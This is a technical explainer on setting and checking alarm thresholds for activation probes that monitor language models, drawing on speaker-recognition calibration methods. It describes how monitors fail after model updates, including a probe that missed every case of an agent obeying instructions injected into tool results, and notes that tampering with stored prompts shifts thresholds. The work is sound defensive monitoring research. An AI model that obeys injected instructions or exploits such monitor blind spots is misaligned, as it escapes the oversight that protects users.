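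Shire and Kim tested 18 combinations of model update and dataset with the threshold set for 1% false positives. The false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of them, rising in ten and falling in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from turning the base version of Mistral-7B into a chat model. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that case, which was the largest AUROC change in any of the 18. Recall rose from 40% to 79%, so a developer who looked only at recall would have thought the probe had improved.

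The next release of the same chat model had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value and recall fell from 74% to 37%, although AUROC barely changed (0.978 to 0.973).

Most of the large rises occurred when a base model became a chat model. In those tests the chat models also received prompts without their usual formatting, so the kind of update may not be the only cause. A looser target of 5% false positives reduced the number of large errors, but the actual rate was still off by a factor of two or more in 6 of the 18 cases.

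Even a short fine-tune can push a threshold's false-positive rate far from its target. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the probe's false-positive rate at Mistral's worst layer was 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Further training on either dataset didn't make the error worse. Each dataset had only one training run, so the exact ratios may not repeat.

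New inputs can cause the same problem without any change to the model. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used a probe to predict when an agent would carry out instructions injected into the tool results it read. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two monitors with thresholds set for 10% false alarms had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

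### Estimating the new false-positive rate

A developer who has kept the harmless prompts used to set the threshold can check it without new labels. Let μ and σ be the average and standard deviation of these prompts' scores, and T the threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ).

Shire and Kim compute this estimate before and after an update and raise a warning if it has doubled or halved. For example, suppose the threshold T is −0.5 and the stored prompts' scores have an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the estimate is 1%. If the update changes the average to −3.1 and the standard deviation to 1.8, the threshold is only 1.44 standard deviations above the average, and the estimate rises to 7.4%.

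They tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, measuring the true change on separate harmless prompts.

| Check | Warned when the rate had doubled or halved | Stayed silent otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Average and spread of harmless scores | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Any difference in the score distribution (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 97% | 54% |
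| Duan's criteria for a drop in AUROC | 2% | 100% |

Comparing the old and new activations is not a substitute either. A standard measure of similarity between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B activations stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, but the probe's false-positive rate tripled.

With 1,000 stored prompts, counting those that score above the threshold is as good as using the formula, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The formula is more useful for small sets. With 100 normally distributed scores and a true rate of 1%, its standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, half that of a count. But in eight of the nine cases that Shire and Kim examined, the top 1% of harmless scores lay further out than a normal distribution predicts. A threshold calculated from the formula to flag 1% of harmless prompts would therefore usually flag more, so the formula is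 better used for warnings and the actual scores for setting the threshold.

### Resetting the threshold

To reset the threshold, the developer runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model, scores them with the probe and sorts the scores. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the tenth-highest score becomes the new threshold. The same procedure works for a probe with new weights, including a realigned probe, which often has the wrong false-positive rate even when it ranks prompts well.

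Shire and Kim tried this on nine of their 18 cases, including eight in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in every case. Recall didn't always return to its old level. For the Mistral update, it was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset, and on a second dataset it fell from 71% to 63%. The old threshold had given 79% recall, but with fifteen times as many false alarms.

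The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic. *The base case* (2026), a concurrent study that Shire and Kim summarise, reports that resetting the threshold on harmless inputs restores the intended false-positive rate only if those inputs come from the population on which the developer originally validated the threshold. Even then, an average rate can hide a much larger increase on one type of prompt. When Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many safe prompts that sound dangerous.

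If the developer sets the threshold on random traffic instead of stored prompts, it will be too high, because the harmful texts in the traffic cluster near the top of the scores, where the threshold has to go. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.93 and normally distributed scores, and 1% of the traffic is harmful. A threshold that flags 1% of all traffic flags only 0.7% of harmless texts, and recall is 34% instead of the 40% it would be if the probe flagged 1% of harmless texts. The error grows when harmful texts become more common. When Shire and Kim kept an old alarm rate on new traffic in which the harmful share had risen from 1% to 5%, recall fell to between 21% and 32%. A person or a stronger classifier should therefore check the highest-scoring texts in a traffic sample before the developer sets the threshold on it.

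Anyone who can alter the stored prompts can also move the threshold, so developers must protect them from tampering.

### How many harmless prompts to collect

With n independent harmless prompts, the standard error of a measured false-positive rate p is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 1%, the standard error is 1 percentage point with 100 prompts, 0.3 points with 1,000 and 0.1 points with 10,000. A threshold set on those prompts is uncertain by about the same amount.

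| Harmless prompts | Threshold | 95% range of the true false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest score | 0.03–3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.5–1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.8–1.2% |

The threshold needs to be checked on a separate set of prompts, because the developer chose it to flag 1% of the harmless prompts used to set it, and checking it on those would show 1% in every row. The prompts used to set the threshold should also be separate from those used to train the probe, because training lowers the scores of the harmless examples it uses. For example, suppose activations vary equally in 100 independent directions, the best possible AUROC is 0.93, and a mean-difference probe is trained on 100 texts from each class. A threshold set at the top 1% of the score distribution for harmless training texts would flag about 2.7% of new harmless texts.

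Some developers need a guarantee that the rate won't exceed the target, instead of a threshold that hits it on average. Gao uses an older statistical result for this. If the threshold is the highest of m harmless scores, the chance that more than a share α of new harmless texts will exceed it is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this chance below 5%, m must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α),

which is 59 prompts for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. The guarantee makes the monitor less sensitive. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% limit, the developer would have to flag only scores above the fifth-highest, which gives an average false-positive rate of 0.5%. In one of Gao's experiments only 23 independent harmless cases were available, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold at all.

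A monitor that scores each step of a task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the steps are independent, a 1% false alarm rate per step gives a harmless ten-step task a 9.6% chance of at least one alarm, and a 5% rate gives it a 40% chance. Scores within a task are usually correlated, which lowers these figures by an unknown amount. If reviewers examine whole tasks, the developer should take the highest score in each harmless task and set the threshold on those maxima. A hundred tasks then count as 100 examples, however many steps they contain.

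### Converting scores into probabilities

A reset threshold gives the intended false-positive rate but doesn't say what a score means. Speaker-recognition engineers usually add score calibration, which converts a score into a log-likelihood ratio: the logarithm of how many times more probable the score is if the two voices match than if they don't. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) describes the standard method, a logistic regression with two parameters. For a probe score s, it gives

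ℓ = αs + β.

If a share π of the traffic is harmful, the probability that a text with this score is harmful is

1/(1 + e^−(ℓ + γ)), where γ = ln(π/(1 − π)).

The formula separates the probe's evidence from how common harmful texts are, so a developer can fit α and β on balanced data and then change only γ for real traffic. It also gives a threshold that accounts for how bad each kind of error is. If 1% of texts are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the probe should flag a text when ℓ exceeds ln(99/10) ≈ 2.29.

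As long as α is positive, calibration keeps the texts in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC or the recall at a fixed false-positive rate. A developer who only wants 1% false positives doesn't need it. Calibration is more useful when the share of harmful texts changes or when several monitors have to share one scale.

Calibration needs positive examples as well as harmless texts, but far fewer than training a probe does, because it fits only two parameters. Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, found that ordinary calibration of a speaker recogniser was overconfident with data from 3 speakers (9 matching and 27 non-matching scores). A Bayesian version, which averages over all plausible parameter values instead of using one estimate, did clearly better. With 10 speakers (30 matching and 405 non-matching scores), the difference disappeared.

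*System performance as a function of calibration methods, sample size* (Wang and Hughes, 2021) reports simulations in which calibration was repeated 100 times at each of several sample sizes. The error measure was 0 for perfect scores and 1 for uninformative ones. With 20 speakers, ordinary logistic regression averaged just under 0.4, but the best and worst runs differed by 0.27. With 100 speakers, they differed by 0.06. The test sets grew along with the calibration sets, so part of this reduction came from steadier testing. Wang and Hughes recommend ordinary logistic regression above about 40 speakers. Below that, regularised and Bayesian versions varied less between runs but had a higher average error.

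Each speaker in that simulation supplied one matching score, so the closest equivalent for a probe is about 40 independent positive texts. This number is only a rough guide because neither experiment involved language-model activations.

Engineers sometimes supplement a small labelled set with examples whose labels are inferred. *The HCCL system for VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2022* (2023) combined 50 labelled speakers with 70 whose identities came from clustering, and calibration on the resulting 40,000 comparisons still helped. In *Generative Modelling for Unsupervised Score Calibration* (2013), Brümmer and Garcia-Romero used no labels. They fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to a large set of scores and did nearly as well as supervised calibration in two NIST evaluations. Fitting a mixture without labels is riskier for a probe on traffic with few harmful texts, because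 the smaller distribution may correspond to texts that share a language or prompt format instead of harmful texts.

More calibration data can't make up for data collected under the wrong conditions. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* reports that calibration can be severely wrong when it is fitted under conditions that differ from those in use, and neither method that Brümmer and Swart tested could correct for such a difference.

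### Normalising scores within groups

Calibration applies the same formula to every score. Score normalisation, another standard step in speaker recognition, corrects for the fact that some voices get high scores against almost everyone. The system compares an enrolled speaker e with a cohort of other people and rescales each of that speaker's scores:

s′ = (s − μₑ)/σₑ,

where μₑ and σₑ are the average and standard deviation of the speaker's scores against the cohort. Other versions do the same for the test recording, average the two results, or use only the most similar cohort members. Because each speaker gets a different correction, normalisation can change the ranking.

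Li and Lee (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification*, stress that normalisation makes scores more comparable but doesn't guarantee that they are calibrated. On the hardest of their test lists, one system had an equal error rate of 1.98%. Normalisation with the 100 most similar cohort speakers lowered it to 1.81%, and calibration then lowered it to 1.69%. Calibration could improve the ranking because it also used the length of the recordings and other signs of quality.

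A probe may score one language or product higher than another. Suppose half the traffic is in German and every German text, harmful or harmless, scores one standard deviation higher than a comparable English one. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.93 within each language, a single threshold set for an overall false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.9% of harmless German texts and 0.1% of harmless English ones. Recall at that threshold is 49% in German and 16% in English. Subtracting each language's average harmless score from all its scores makes the false-positive rate 1% in both languages and raises overall recall from 32% to 40%.

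The source of the cohort matters more than its size. In *Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification with Domain-Balanced Hard Prototype Mining*, Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck (2020) studied a task in which people enrolled in Farsi. A cohort of 588 Farsi speakers lowered the error rate from 2.14% to 1.69%, while a general cohort from another collection raised it to 2.46%.

A cohort from the right setting can still be too uniform. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, identified speakers in recorded meetings. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the system correctly identified 82% of speech segments without normalisation and 85% with a cohort of 2,170 short outside recordings. When the other enrolled users served as the cohort, the figure dropped to 42%. Many users had enrolled in the same meeting, and the shared microphone made their recordings similar. Normalisation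 then subtracted a correction that their later recordings didn't need. On a second dataset, the outside recordings lowered accuracy from 88% to 81%. A developer who normalises a probe by language should take each language's harmless texts from many customers and compare recall before and after normalisation.

### Measuring recall with few positives

A developer can collect thousands of harmless texts, but positives are scarce, so recall is usually the least certain estimate. The table shows 95% Wilson confidence intervals for the recall of a probe that catches 80% of the positives in its test.

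| Positives caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49–94% |
| 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67–89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% |

A test on 10 positives can reveal a probe that hardly works, but it can't distinguish a mediocre probe from an excellent one. Gao's result of 0 out of 38, for example, is informative because its interval ends at 9%. The AUROC is easier to estimate because it uses each positive's exact rank. If there are plenty of harmless texts and the scores are normally distributed, a measured AUROC of 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 10 positives and 0.01 with 100.

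Comparisons are more precise if both probes score the same positives, because only the texts on which they disagree matter. If the old probe catches 6 of 10 positives and the new one catches the same 6 plus 2 more, they disagree on only two texts. If the probes were equally good, the new one would be the one to catch both of those texts one time in four. With 100 positives, a rise from 60 to 80 that consists of 25 gains and 5 losses would happen by luck about one time in 6,000.

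The way a developer finds the positives can also bias the recall estimate. If they all come from reviewing the old probe's alarms, its recall on them is 100% by construction. An unbiased estimate also requires labelling a random sample of texts that raised no alarm. Suppose a probe flags 1,420 of 100,000 texts and reviewers find that 430 of these are harmful. They then label 500 of the remaining 98,580 texts and find three more harmful ones. This suggests that the probe missed about 590 harmful texts, for a recall of 42%. Because the estimate of missed texts rests on only three examples, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from 20% to 68%.

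A probe's average performance can hide a kind of input on which it fails completely. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic were weighted 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. At the resulting threshold, their linear probe that averages over tokens flagged 1% of ordinary short prompts and 11% of harmless cybersecurity questions. It caught 86% of short attack prompts, 37% of attacks spread over several turns, and 1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts.

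A small labelled set for each category of harm can show when a model update has made a probe miss harmful prompts in that category. Shire and Kim deliberately trained updates that made their probe miss one category. For some of these updates, neither the overall AUROC nor the estimated false-positive rate revealed the problem. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category identified all eight updates in which recall on the missed category remained at least 10 points lower after the threshold was reset. They designed this check after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new updates.

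### Splitting the positives between fitting and testing

Methods that use no target labels, such as realignment and covariance alignment, leave every labelled positive available for testing, while a method that learns from labels has to split the positives between fitting and testing. With 20 positives, fitting on 10 and testing on the other 10 gives a weaker probe and a very wide confidence interval.

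Cross-validation uses the positives more efficiently. The developer divides the 20 into five groups of four, trains the probe on four groups and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been tested once. Every positive is therefore scored by a probe that wasn't trained on it. The five probes have different score scales, so each needs its own threshold, set on harmless texts outside its training data. The developer then counts the positives caught across all five groups. Finally, the developer trains the final probe on all 20 positives, which will usually make it slightly better than the five tested ones.

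Texts from the same conversation, customer or template must stay in the same group, because near-copies split between the training and test data can make the result misleadingly good or bad. The five probes share most of their training data, so an ordinary confidence interval for the total is somewhat too narrow.

Every choice that uses the test positives makes the result less trustworthy. If a developer tries several penalties, layers and adaptation methods and reports the best cross-validated score, that score is too high. One remedy is nested cross-validation, which repeats those choices within each training set. With so few positives, it is simpler and often better to fix the settings in advance, using source data or published results.

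### Comparisons that explain the gain

An adapted probe may improve for reasons unrelated to the adaptation. Each comparison below rules out one such reason.

| Compare the adapted probe with | An advantage suggests that |
|---|---|
| The frozen probe with a reset threshold | The new weights help, not just the new threshold |
| The best label-free method | The target labels were worth collecting |
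| A text-only classifier trained on the same labels | Activations help beyond the wording of the texts |
| Random directions, or equally many random coordinates | The chosen features matter |
| Realignment fitted on shuffled pairs | The map depends on matching each text with itself |

All the probes should use the same test texts, and each needs its own threshold, set to give the same false-positive rate. Otherwise, an adapted probe may seem to catch more only because it raises more alarms, as the frozen Mistral probe did.

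The text-only classifier can be as simple as a logistic regression on word counts. It helps reveal when one class has its own vocabulary or format. McKenzie and colleagues used one while building their training data to remove examples it could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". A stronger comparison is a language model that reads the same text. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best language-model baseline caught 55% of high-stakes cases, compared with 43% for the probe, but it used far more compute.

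Gao adds that the text classifier should receive all the input the model had processed when the probe made its prediction. The activations are a fixed function of that input, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the input lacks. A probe can still outperform the text classifier in practice because the model has turned the text into a form that a simple classifier can use.

Random controls matter most for methods that select features or fit fewer weights. In Jafar and colleagues' experiments, random coordinates produced most of the gain that seemed to come from careful selection. For realignment, the equivalent control is Duan's map fitted on shuffled pairs. If the shuffled map works as well as the real one, the improvement came from something other than the pairing, such as a change in scale or an easy test set.

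With few positives, the developer should also choose the main comparison before seeing any results. Suppose five methods each have a true recall of 80% and their errors are independent. On a test with 10 positives, the highest-scoring method will catch 9.3 on average, so reporting only that method would overstate its recall by an average of 13 percentage points.
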